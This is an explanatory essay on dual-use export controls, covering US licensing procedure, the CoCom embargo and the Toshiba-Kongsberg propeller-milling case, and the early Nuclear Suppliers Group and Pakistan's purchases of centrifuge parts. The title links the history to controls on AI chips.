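# Export Controls on Dual-Use Technology: How Ordinary Trade Supplied Weapons Programmes, and What This Means for AI Chips

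## How dual-use export controls work

Dual-use export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends abroad certain civilian goods, software or technical knowledge that could also have military uses. They mainly aim to limit proliferation, which is the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the means to make and deliver them, to more states or groups. Trade can contribute to that spread because a weapons programme needs a lot of ordinary industrial equipment. The legal scholar Kanetake recounts in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that, after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's nuclear programme was found to have relied on imports from a number of Western companies. More recently, the United States has applied the same kind of control to advanced computer chips, which could help China develop military systems that run on artificial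 intelligence, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, defines a dual-use item as one that has civil uses and also uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. Almost anything has a second use. Kanetake observes that a golf club can serve as a bludgeon, but golf clubs don't need export licences. Governments worry about items that would make a real difference to a military programme, and many of these are mundane. Sodium fluoride is added to toothpaste and drinking water, and it can also be used to make a nerve agent. Héau, Maletta and Brockmann (2025), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out in their teaching text *Export Control* that triethanolamine, common in soap and cosmetics, is on the control lists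 because it is a precursor of mustard gas.

Such a chemical, like a machine tool or a computer, has many civilian buyers for each military one, and a ban would harm them all. It would also send their business to foreign competitors. Héau and colleagues note that controls imposed by one state alone have limited effect unless that state has a monopoly on the item. A ban also faces a legal obstacle, because the treaties against biological and chemical weapons oblige their members to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. So governments mostly allow the trade but ask to review it first. In *Revising export control lists*, Evans (2014) calls export controls a "trade enabler", since the realistic alternative to licensing sensitive goods would be not selling them at all.

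### One licence application, step by step

Evans argues that any control system assumes officials can define the items, know whom to keep them from, and actually control the transfer. A hypothetical sale under American rules shows how far each assumption holds. A manufacturer in Ohio has an order for a computer-controlled milling machine from a trading company abroad, which says it will resell the machine to a factory making irrigation pumps. The machine would suit either that factory or a workshop making missile parts.

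The manufacturer first checks the control list, a published list of items that need a licence to export. The list usually defines items by technical thresholds and seldom names products. In Evans's example, the European Union's list gives a long technical description of the sensor inside an infrared camera but never uses the words "infrared cameras". Someone therefore has to decide whether the product ordered matches a list entry. A manufacturer that is unsure can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer under its *Part 750*, the chapter of the US regulations on licence applications. Officials can be more confident at this step than at any other, because the facts come from the seller's own engineers and another engineer could check them by measuring the product.

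Next, officials look at the destination, since the same machine may need a licence for one country and none for another. They can read the country off the form, but whether the machine stays there depends on the buyer. Governments call it diversion when an exported item goes to a user or a use other than the one declared. Trading companies are well placed to divert goods because their business is reselling them.

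That makes the end user (whoever finally operates the machine) and the end use (what they make with it) the hardest part of the application. In this sale the trading company is only the importer and the pump factory is the end user, and the application has to name both companies. Governments may also want an end-user certificate, the buyer's signed statement of who will use the item and for what. Officials can compare the names with watch lists and intelligence reports, and they can order a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is and whether it is reliable. If the factory or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account. A visit can confirm that the factory exists and makes pumps, but not what the trading company intends to do later. BIS grants licences "in reliance on representations the applicant made", and the applicant is largely passing on what the buyer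 told it. A false statement makes the licence void from the day of issue, which helps a prosecutor but does not recover the machine.

A licensing decision can be made carefully and still be criticised later. In January 2012, Britain licensed exports of sodium fluoride and another chemical to Syria because it found no grounds at the time to refuse. Germany had granted 98 licences for dual-use chemicals to Syria between 1998 and 2011. After the sarin attack in the Ghouta area of Damascus in August 2013, newspapers in both countries blamed the licensing authorities, although Kanetake notes that there was no credible evidence that the licensed chemicals had been used in the weapon.

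BIS must act on the application for the milling machine within nine days of registering it, and it sends the file to other departments unless it can settle the matter itself. The Department of Energy looks mainly at nuclear risks and the Department of Defense at national security, while the State Department has an interest in most categories. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a missing reply as no objection. Disagreements can go through three successively higher committees, but BIS must resolve the case or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting some delays such as pre-licence checks and questions to the exporter. The departments' review adds a test that does not rely on the buyer's honesty. For example, an engineer at the Department of Energy may notice that the machine is far more precise than irrigation pumps require, which would not prove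 that the buyer lied but would be a reason to ask about it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. In fiscal 2023 it handled nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days and approved 85 per cent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The approval rate alone does not show that officials are lax, because exporters probably do not apply for sales that they expect officials to refuse.

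If the reviewers have doubts about the trading company but not enough to refuse the licence, they can attach conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) counted 54 standard conditions, such as a prohibition on military end uses, and found conditions on 99 per cent of the licences that the Commerce Department had approved for "countries of concern" (China, India and Russia among them) in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. For the milling machine, a condition might forbid the factory to move or resell it without permission. Such a condition is useful only if the factory knows about it. GAO's auditors visited 25 companies abroad and found that 5 had a copy of their conditions. The rules now require the licence holder to send the conditions in writing to the parties they bind.

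The licence limits the number and total value of the machines that may be exported, and normally lasts four years. At the port, a customs officer must judge whether the crate matches its papers. Once the machine leaves, it is beyond the officer's reach. It may be moved to another ship in a third country. This practice, called transshipment, is a routine part of freight but can also hide a destination, and Héau and colleagues regard goods on such journeys as particularly vulnerable to diversion. If the manufacturer instead sells the know-how and sends it by email, customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

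Months later, an American official may carry out a post-shipment verification, visiting the factory to check that the machine is at the location listed in the export papers. The official rates the result favourable, unfavourable or, if something prevented the check, unverified. Such visits are rare. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 for fiscal 2024, against 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong. That is roughly one in 10,000, but most of those exports never needed a licence. GAO made a fairer comparison in 2004, when it found completed checks on 428 of 7,680 licences for countries of concern, or about 6 per cent.

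The follow-up has been poor too. Of the 642 checks that BIS selected for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the Inspector General found 99 still open. Officials had never carried out 23 of those, and in 13 other cases they had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list. Three-quarters of the officials whom GAO surveyed about their checks said that they lacked training in key technologies. Even a well-trained official can see only that a machine is in its place on the day of the visit, and has to rely on the factory's account of what it cut before then.

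### Listed and unlisted items

These rules apply only if the milling machine is on the list. A slightly less precise model might fall just under the threshold, and an exporter could then sell it without a licence to a weapons programme that could make do with it. Catch-all controls, which spread in the years after the Gulf War, are meant to close that gap. They require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item may serve a weapons programme.

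An exporter needs to understand its own product to apply a list, but it needs to understand its customer to apply a catch-all rule, and the manufacturer in Ohio knows very little about a trading company on another continent. Héau and colleagues describe catch-all controls as particularly reliant on intelligence and on the diligence of exporters. If the story about irrigation pumps is convincing and no intelligence service has reason to doubt it, no one applies the catch-all rule.

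Governments could instead write broader lists, but Evans explains that broad entries bring in more applications, most of them harmless, and require more officials to interpret them. Narrow entries avoid controlling harmless trade but go out of date as technology changes, and a very exact public description of a sensitive item can come close to a blueprint for it.

### National law and supplier regimes

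Most entries on national control lists come from supplier regimes such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common lists. This practice goes back to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc.

The members of a supplier regime decide by consensus, which makes them more likely to carry out what they agree but also lets a single member hold up a new entry on the control list. The regime is not a treaty organisation and issues no licences, so each government has to put an agreed entry into its own law, staff an office to apply it and prosecute those who ignore it. A manufacturer in Ohio is bound by American regulations, not by the regime's decisions. The European Union comes closest to an exception because its dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state, but national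 authorities still make the licensing decisions and sometimes interpret the rules differently.

### Stopping a purchase and slowing it down

If BIS refuses the licence, the trading company can approach a manufacturer in another country, look for a second-hand machine or settle for a worse one. How far the refusal sets the programme back depends on foreign availability, the degree to which a buyer can get a comparable item from suppliers outside the controlling states. The programme may lose a few months if foreign availability is high, but it may have to learn to build the machine itself if availability is low.

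Evans accordingly lists "imposing delays and adding costs" as a reason for having controls in its own right, alongside preventing foreign supply. When inspectors find a controlled milling machine in a missile plant, they have shown that the controls did not stop that purchase, but the plant may still have waited three years for the machine and paid a middleman double. Delay is harder to demonstrate, because it means comparing the programme with how it would have gone without the controls, which nobody observed. Records of failed orders, inflated prices and work held up for want of a part are about the best evidence a historian can get.

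### Control lag

Controls also cannot slow purchases made before the controls are agreed. Control lag is the number of years between the first documented purchase of a technology for a weapons programme and an agreed multilateral control on it. Governments first have to notice the purchases, which is difficult when each one looks like normal trade. Supplier states then have to agree on a control, and they may differ about the danger, the threshold and whose industry will bear the cost. After that, each state has to put the agreement into national law and practice. The basic count stops at the agreement and leaves out this last step, so it understates how long a buyer could keep buying.

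The control lag depends heavily on the choice of dates. Suppose that a programme bought its first milling machine in 1980, an intelligence service noticed in 1984, the suppliers agreed on a control in 1989, and the last important supplier changed its law in 1992. The lag from first purchase to agreed control is nine years. Someone defending the governments could count from 1984, when the intelligence service noticed, and get five years. Counting from the first purchase until the machines became harder to buy, in 1992, gives twelve. The first documented purchase may also not be the first purchase, so the lag grows whenever an inspector or a court finds an older invoice. On the other hand, some suppliers may have had national controls well before the common one, in which case the lag overstates how open the market was.

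In real cases, the length of the delay before control depends just as much on which event counts as control. According to Héau and colleagues, the Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1974 but adopted its guidelines for dual-use items only in 1992. Counting to the group's founding therefore gives a delay 18 years shorter than counting to the guidelines, which covered machine tools.

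## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

By 1992 Western governments had jointly controlled machine tool exports for some forty years, but only those to communist countries. They did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies agreed to create in November 1949 and which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its members disbanded it in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later.

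The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, so CoCom came too late to keep it from becoming a nuclear power. The allies could hope at most to keep the Soviet armed forces some years behind their own.

### A committee without a treaty

No treaty bound CoCom's members. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that anyone had ever written the founding agreement down. The members had a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules they adopted unanimously. West German officials told the office that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because the French and others would not acknowledge it publicly. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, reports that CoCom had a permanent secretariat of only about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

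At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the communist bloc, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the American aid.

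The members negotiated three lists in Paris, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, because it held the dual-use items, such as computers, jet engines and metalworking machinery. It banned some items unless the committee gave special permission, limited the quantity of others, and left the rest free to sell as long as the seller's government monitored where they went. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and stood at about 150 in the 1970s. These counts are estimates from national lists and interviews, because CoCom kept its own lists secret.

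Every member had a veto, and it mattered most in the exceptions procedure. A government whose company wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask the weekly meeting for one-off permission, which a single objection could block. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of what CoCom implies for today's controls on China, reports that exceptions ran into the thousands annually during the détente of the 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment gives slightly lower figures of 1,057 to 1,798 requests a year from 1974 to 1977. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

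CoCom refused very few requests. In 1977 it turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Yet American companies were behind about two-fifths of the requests in those four years, largely because they led the world in computers. The refusal rate would probably have been higher if governments had not often kept awkward cases from the committee.

*Swimming with the coelacanth* (Agar, 2024), a history based on British archives, describes the bargaining over one British sale. In 1970 the United States vetoed the sale of two computers, which contained American components, by ICL, Britain's national computer company, to a Soviet physics institute. Prime Minister Edward Heath appealed personally to President Nixon, who relented two months later, but the Americans wanted British support for tight controls on computers in the next review of the embargo lists. British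 companies suspected that Washington was protecting IBM as much as Western security.

China faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union for much of this time. CoCom's members imposed them during the Korean War and dropped this "China differential" in 1957. Gong (2025) recounts in *Computers for China* that they introduced another in 1969, covering 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. After Nixon's opening to China, the allies competed for Chinese orders, and by March 1975 only computers remained on the list. In 1972, a Japanese company had suggested that Japan's prime minister take some computers to Beijing as souvenirs, but the government could not get CoCom's approval.

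### The Bucy Report

In February 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board (1976), a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, argued that the United States was controlling the wrong things. Learning to make computers helps a country more than buying one, because it can then supply its whole army. In his covering memorandum, the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chip maker Texas Instruments, called the control of "design and manufacturing know-how" vital to American technological superiority.

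Wrubel writes that the task force wanted the closest controls on detailed instruction in how to design and make an item, and on "keystone" equipment, the manufacturing, inspection and testing machines on which a production line depends. The task force also worried about products that came with sophisticated information on how to operate or apply them.

The idea was not wholly new. In 1966 a British notice to exporters had warned that revealing know-how to communist countries would defeat the purpose of the controls. The idea was also hard to turn into rules, because officials can often tell a military radio from a civilian one, but the skill of making good circuits serves both. The Pentagon responded to the report with a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, from computer networks to underwater systems. The task force also thought that ordinary commercial computers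 should be controlled, because their wide use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. A rule based on that reasoning would seem to leave very little uncontrolled. Agar notes that British officials showed little support for the approach.

### How the Soviet Union obtained Western technology

Soviet industry could read about or buy much of what it wanted. Wrubel, drawing on a 1982 CIA report, lists published literature, legal trade and scientific conferences among the open channels. Some of the legal purchases were important. The Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings. Such bearings go into many kinds of civilian machinery, but Lind and Mastanduno write that the grinding machines likely helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. Western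 equipment also went into the Kama River truck plant, and the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 used trucks made there.

To get items that CoCom would not release, Soviet agencies went through front companies that posed as Western buyers, or through Western firms willing to overlook violations. They could also buy a machine legally for a civilian factory and then move it to a military one. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire technology. The directorate placed agents in Western companies and bribed customs officials, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were working on this.

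Wrubel describes two acquisition programmes. In one, the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, collected single pieces of hardware and blueprints for designers to study. In the other, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services looked for dual-use manufacturing and test equipment to put straight into weapons factories, the kind of equipment that had worried Bucy's task force.

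In 1982 John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, said that the Soviet intelligence services had obtained some 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. His figure included technology they had collected openly as well as what they had stolen.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of the embargo began as an ordinary enquiry in autumn 1979, when a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, to find it a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair (Wicken, 1988), the company found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, took over the paperwork because Japanese export officials were already watching Wako Koeki. Toshiba Machine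 agreed to sell four large machines for shaping ship propellers, for about $17 million.

The Soviet buyers wanted Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, to supply the computers that steer the cutting tools. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, in April 1981. A second order, for four more Toshiba milling machines, followed in 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

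Any shipyard can use a propeller-milling machine, and CoCom let its members sell simpler models to the Soviet bloc. The machines that Toshiba Machine sold, with controllers from Kongsberg, were well beyond what CoCom allowed. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a permitted model for a civilian facility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers would run less capable machinery. Both governments approved the exports. Wicken points out that neither country's customs service was equipped to check the machines against their papers. Technicians from both companies then went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where the machines were to cut propellers, and helped get them running.

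Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches. Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. Its president then told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to the company inquiry reported in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Toshiba was facing sanctions by the time of that inquiry and so had a motive to blame France, but the French government did not deny the sale. It argued that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom had not been working very well anyway.

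Kongsberg had its own motives, since its computer division was close to bankruptcy and, Wicken adds, many European engineers saw CoCom's rules as a way of protecting American industry. The company illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, most of them only slightly over the limit. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

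In December 1985, Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's former representative in Moscow, wrote to CoCom about the sale, which no licensing office had discovered. He had lost his job and had reportedly demanded money from Toshiba for his silence. King's College London reports another account, in which the Pentagon noticed first because Soviet submarines had become quieter, and both accounts may be true.

Even then, the Japanese government was hard to convince. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified article by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, records that American officials took their evidence to Tokyo twice in 1986. Japan rejected it both times, the second time relying on information from Toshiba itself. Norway opened a serious investigation early in 1987, and Japan admitted the violation that summer, more than six years after Kongsberg signed its contract.

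CoCom had banned these machines before the Soviet Union ordered them, so the controls did not come too late in this case. Enforcement failed because officials in two countries accepted a false description of the machines, which an engineer could have checked by looking at them.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more, and barred C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months. Toshiba Machine's president and two executives of the parent company resigned. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the sale of the machines. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had run out before the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed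 Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In August 1988 the US Congress passed trade sanctions against the companies, although the Reagan administration had argued that working with the allies to improve CoCom would do more good.

### Did the machines make the submarines quieter?

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and a badly shaped propeller makes a submarine easier to hear. American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. King's College London found estimates of the damage to the US Navy that ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so it is hard to take any of them seriously. Some of the people quoting such figures also had a motive for doing so. The CIA officer recalled that many in the Defense Department had used and leaked the agency's information to argue for more spending on submarines.

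Wicken collects much evidence that the machines mattered less. Soviet submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the late 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers estimated that their noise fell by about half every three years. Much of a nuclear submarine's noise comes from its machinery, which a better propeller does not make quieter. Soviet scientists had published important work on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974, and experts thought that Soviet workers could finish good propellers by hand, as American yards still largely did. An American spy ring under John Walker had also given the Soviet navy the US Navy's methods of tracking submarines. Of the seven new classes of Soviet submarine that Wicken lists as introduced between 1981 and 1985, three had appeared by the end of 1983, when Toshiba's first two machines were only just in place.

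The machines still helped the Soviet navy, which had around 300 submarines, because finishing a propeller by hand is slow. The Norwegian government and the director of its defence research institute concluded that the machines had mainly let Soviet yards make more good propellers. That seems the most plausible reading. If it is right, an embargo that held would have given the US Navy some extra years in which much of the Soviet fleet was still noisy.

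### How far the embargo held the Soviet Union back

Most estimates of the embargo's overall effect come from people who worked on it. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control effort, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Mountain was well informed but hardly neutral, and he credited the controls with only part of the lead.

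A former Directorate T engineer had passed the West a set of papers known as the Farewell documents. The Defense Department later calculated from them that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The documents were good evidence of what the Soviets had collected but weaker evidence of what the collecting had achieved, because Soviet engineers were presumably making some progress of their own. The starting figure is also hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of five years at most by 1978, unless the two estimates measured different things.

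Pentagon studies, which the National Academy of Sciences cited in 1987, estimated that free access to the controlled technology would cut Soviet military costs by $500 million to $1 billion a year. The United States would then have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The American figures make the controls look well worth their cost, but the Soviet savings are small for a superpower's armed forces. Savings that small roughly fit the view of Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, who thought that CoCom was only making things "marginally more expensive" for Moscow.

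The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book examined how Soviet industry used Western technology, gave the most careful verdict. He concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay their development, but he did not estimate how many years the delay lasted.

Hanson had good reason to be cautious, because Soviet industry often made poor use of the technology it got. Factory managers risked missing their quotas when they installed unfamiliar equipment. In the chemical industry, which imported a lot of Western plant, Hanson found that the imports led to lasting dependence on foreign suppliers. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say how many hands to use and which way to turn. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory,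 military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

Judging by the chemical industry, the Soviet Union would have lagged in electronics too, even if the West had sold it everything it asked for. Lind and Mastanduno therefore regard Soviet economic inefficiency as perhaps the most important cause of the gap. But the embargo may have made the inefficiency worse. A factory with a smuggled machine could not easily get training or spare parts from the manufacturer. Soviet chip makers relied on copying American designs, and by the time they had reproduced one, the Americans had moved on to the next. They might have copied less if they could have bought the latest production equipment, and none of the estimates accounts for this possibility.

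## Civil nuclear trade and the first supplier lists, 1953 to 1990

While CoCom's members kept atomic equipment from the communist bloc, the United States began promoting civil nuclear technology in much of the rest of the world. President Eisenhower set out the policy, known as Atoms for Peace, in a 1953 speech. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a study of nuclear export controls that draws heavily on British government files, the United States had until then kept atomic technology secret and made no effort to sell it. After the speech, it released much of the information, and exports gradually began.

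Canada made one of the first large transfers. In April 1956 it agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing it, while India provided the site and labour and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) notes that Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first fuel, and that the United States also supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run.

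No outside body could check India's promise, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, did not yet exist. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, India had also insisted on a right to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", which in its view included explosives. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS fuel and called the explosion peaceful. Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India, but CIRUS ran until 2010.

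Canada had known from the start that India was the end user, and India had not needed a front company or a false end-user certificate. Canada had failed only to secure a way of checking how India used what Canada supplied.

### "Especially designed or prepared"

By the time of India's test, many exporters had accepted a firmer rule. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids its members from supplying certain nuclear goods to a country without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting. In the IAEA's wording, the rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

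The treaty does not define that phrase, so 15 states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they also wanted rules that kept commercial competition fair. They drew up a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explains that the buyer must also promise not to use the item for nuclear explosives or re-export it to a country where safeguards would not apply.

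The committee read the phrase narrowly. It listed complete reactors and the reactor parts that officials could easily identify, but left out the main coolant pumps and the casks for shipping spent fuel. Britain had pushed to keep the list as short as possible, according to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), an archive's summary of a British paper from 1979. A licensing officer could apply a short list without guessing at the buyer's intentions, because a reactor has no use outside the nuclear industry. But the list left out all equipment that other factories also use, even when a nuclear plant badly needs it.

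The list also did not bind exporters that had stayed out of the treaty, the most important of which was France. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that the committee's link to the NPT had made its work unacceptable to France. He thought in retrospect that it might have been wiser to draft the conclusions without mentioning the treaty.

### The suppliers' group and its guidelines

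The United States had first tried to coordinate suppliers in the 1960s, when India was looking for a power reactor. It brought Western exporters together to discuss common terms, but France insisted on deciding each sale separately. Ten weeks after India's nuclear test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff took up the idea again. Kissinger worried about proliferation, but he also wanted to stop American officials from "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", according to records that the National Security Archive (2014) published.

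The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to meetings in London, which began in 1975 with Britain in the chair. These seven governments became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group had grown to 15 governments by February 1978, when the IAEA published the group's guidelines and trigger list on their behalf.

Under the guidelines, a buyer had to promise not to use its imports in any nuclear explosion, which closed the loophole that India had used. The buyer also had to guard the material and give assurances about passing it on. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling the two kinds of plant that can yield material for a bomb, but the guidelines did not forbid these sales. An enrichment plant raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

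They also did not require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities. A country that imported a reactor had to open that reactor to inspectors, but it could build another on its own and keep them out. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to close this gap. France refused because full-scope safeguards were "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", according to Vest's memorandum to Kissinger, *September 16-17 Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting* (1975). French officials regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want a second CoCom for nuclear technology. France was also selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant at the time, though it pointed out that it had tightened the safeguards on that sale.

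Before the September 1975 meeting, Britain believed that four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did. To get round the French objection, British officials suggested a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. The Americans doubted France would accept the rule, but hoped it would be unattractive enough to push the French towards a compromise. The French did not move towards one, and the group left the matter open.

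The members spent much less time on what they called "grey area" goods, now known as dual-use goods. The group touched on the subject between 1975 and 1977, but Stewart found that it never discussed controls seriously. A British official wrote in January 1979 that treating every such export as suspect would penalise British industry, while trusting every reasonable explanation would risk diversion.

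### Fourteen years without a full meeting

President Carter took office in January 1977 and concentrated on stopping the spread of reprocessing plants. His administration focused on a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which included customers as well as suppliers. Joseph Nye, who was in charge of non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that this study had delayed the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

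The suppliers held their last full meeting of the decade on 20 and 21 September 1977, although a working group met once more in 1978. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted to continue. The French said that another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicion that the suppliers were ganging up on them, and other officials preferred to wait until after the treaty's review conference in 1980. Nobody seems to have planned a long break, but the members had no date for resuming and did not meet in full again until March 1991.

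### Pakistan buys the parts

After India's test, Pakistan looked for its own source of bomb material. Its government had ordered a reprocessing plant from France. The suppliers' rules worked well against this kind of purchase because the plant was on the trigger list, everyone knew what it was for, and the United States had only one seller to press. France finally cancelled the contract in 1978, according to Craig's 2014 thesis, *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, which draws on British and American archives.

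Pakistan was meanwhile working on enrichment. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had obtained designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The designs came from Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany ran together. Stewart writes that Khan passed on the designs in 1974, returned to Pakistan in 1975 and then used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to buy equipment across Europe. Urenco had already found firms that could make the equipment for a centrifuge plant, so Khan did not have to begin the search himself.

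He also did not need to order a whole plant. ISIS's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2002), a set of case studies from an American research institute, explains that states unable to buy a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant have tended to buy parts, drawings and materials and assemble the plant themselves. By January 1977 a British employee at Urenco's Dutch site had reported that Pakistan was buying large numbers of valves from a Swiss firm. Pakistan also wanted inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. Lifts and many other machines use them, but some types can drive centrifuges.

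British officials knew of Pakistani interest in inverters by October 1975, earlier than the dates given by Stewart (1976) and Craig (December 1976). That month, Dutch officials mentioned to them that Pakistan had approached Emerson, a manufacturer with a British factory in Swindon. According to *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an archive's summary of a later letter from Britain's Department of Energy, none of the three Urenco governments proposed further action. The request did not suggest a security leak because the model was unclassified, inverters had many other uses, and officials did not yet regard Pakistan as a "sensitive" country. Each of these reasons was sensible by itself, although the third is surprising a year after India's test.

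In December 1976 E. S. Harris, the managing director of Emerson's Swindon company, reported a new enquiry from a West German consultancy, which wanted inverters for a government ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. He suspected that they would run centrifuges, and he also pointed out that the order was worth £400,000 and would save jobs. British Nuclear Fuels, the state company that ran Britain's own centrifuges, agreed about the likely use. Officials still hesitated. One at the Ministry of Defence thought the affair might be "wholly innocent", and another, at the Department of Energy, worried that Britain would look silly if the inverters were for a paper mill.

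Exporters rarely give a government so much help, but Britain had no catch-all control or other rule that let it act on his suspicion. Officials were still explaining in March 1978 that British law had appeared to offer no way to prevent the export.

Britain asked West Germany whether its law could stop the order, and waited about nine months for a proper answer. In September 1977 the German export office replied that the inverters were probably for an enrichment plant, but that German law did not apply because a British company was making and exporting them. British lawyers had meanwhile concluded that the German consultancy was the supplier to Pakistan, and that the order was therefore West Germany's responsibility. The first batch left for Rawalpindi at about this time. In October, Ministry of Defence analysts concluded that the inverters could only be for enrichment, and that the full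 order could support a plant making enough uranium for at least ten weapons a year.

### The British debate of 1978

In March 1978 Harris reported another enquiry, for £2 million worth of inverters. A supply agent said they were for a textile mill. Kit Burdess, a British diplomat in Islamabad, doubted this because he knew the factory had no means of spinning cloth. Even so, he advised against blocking the sale without firm proof. He argued that a refusal would show Pakistan that Britain was watching and teach it to hide its purchases better.

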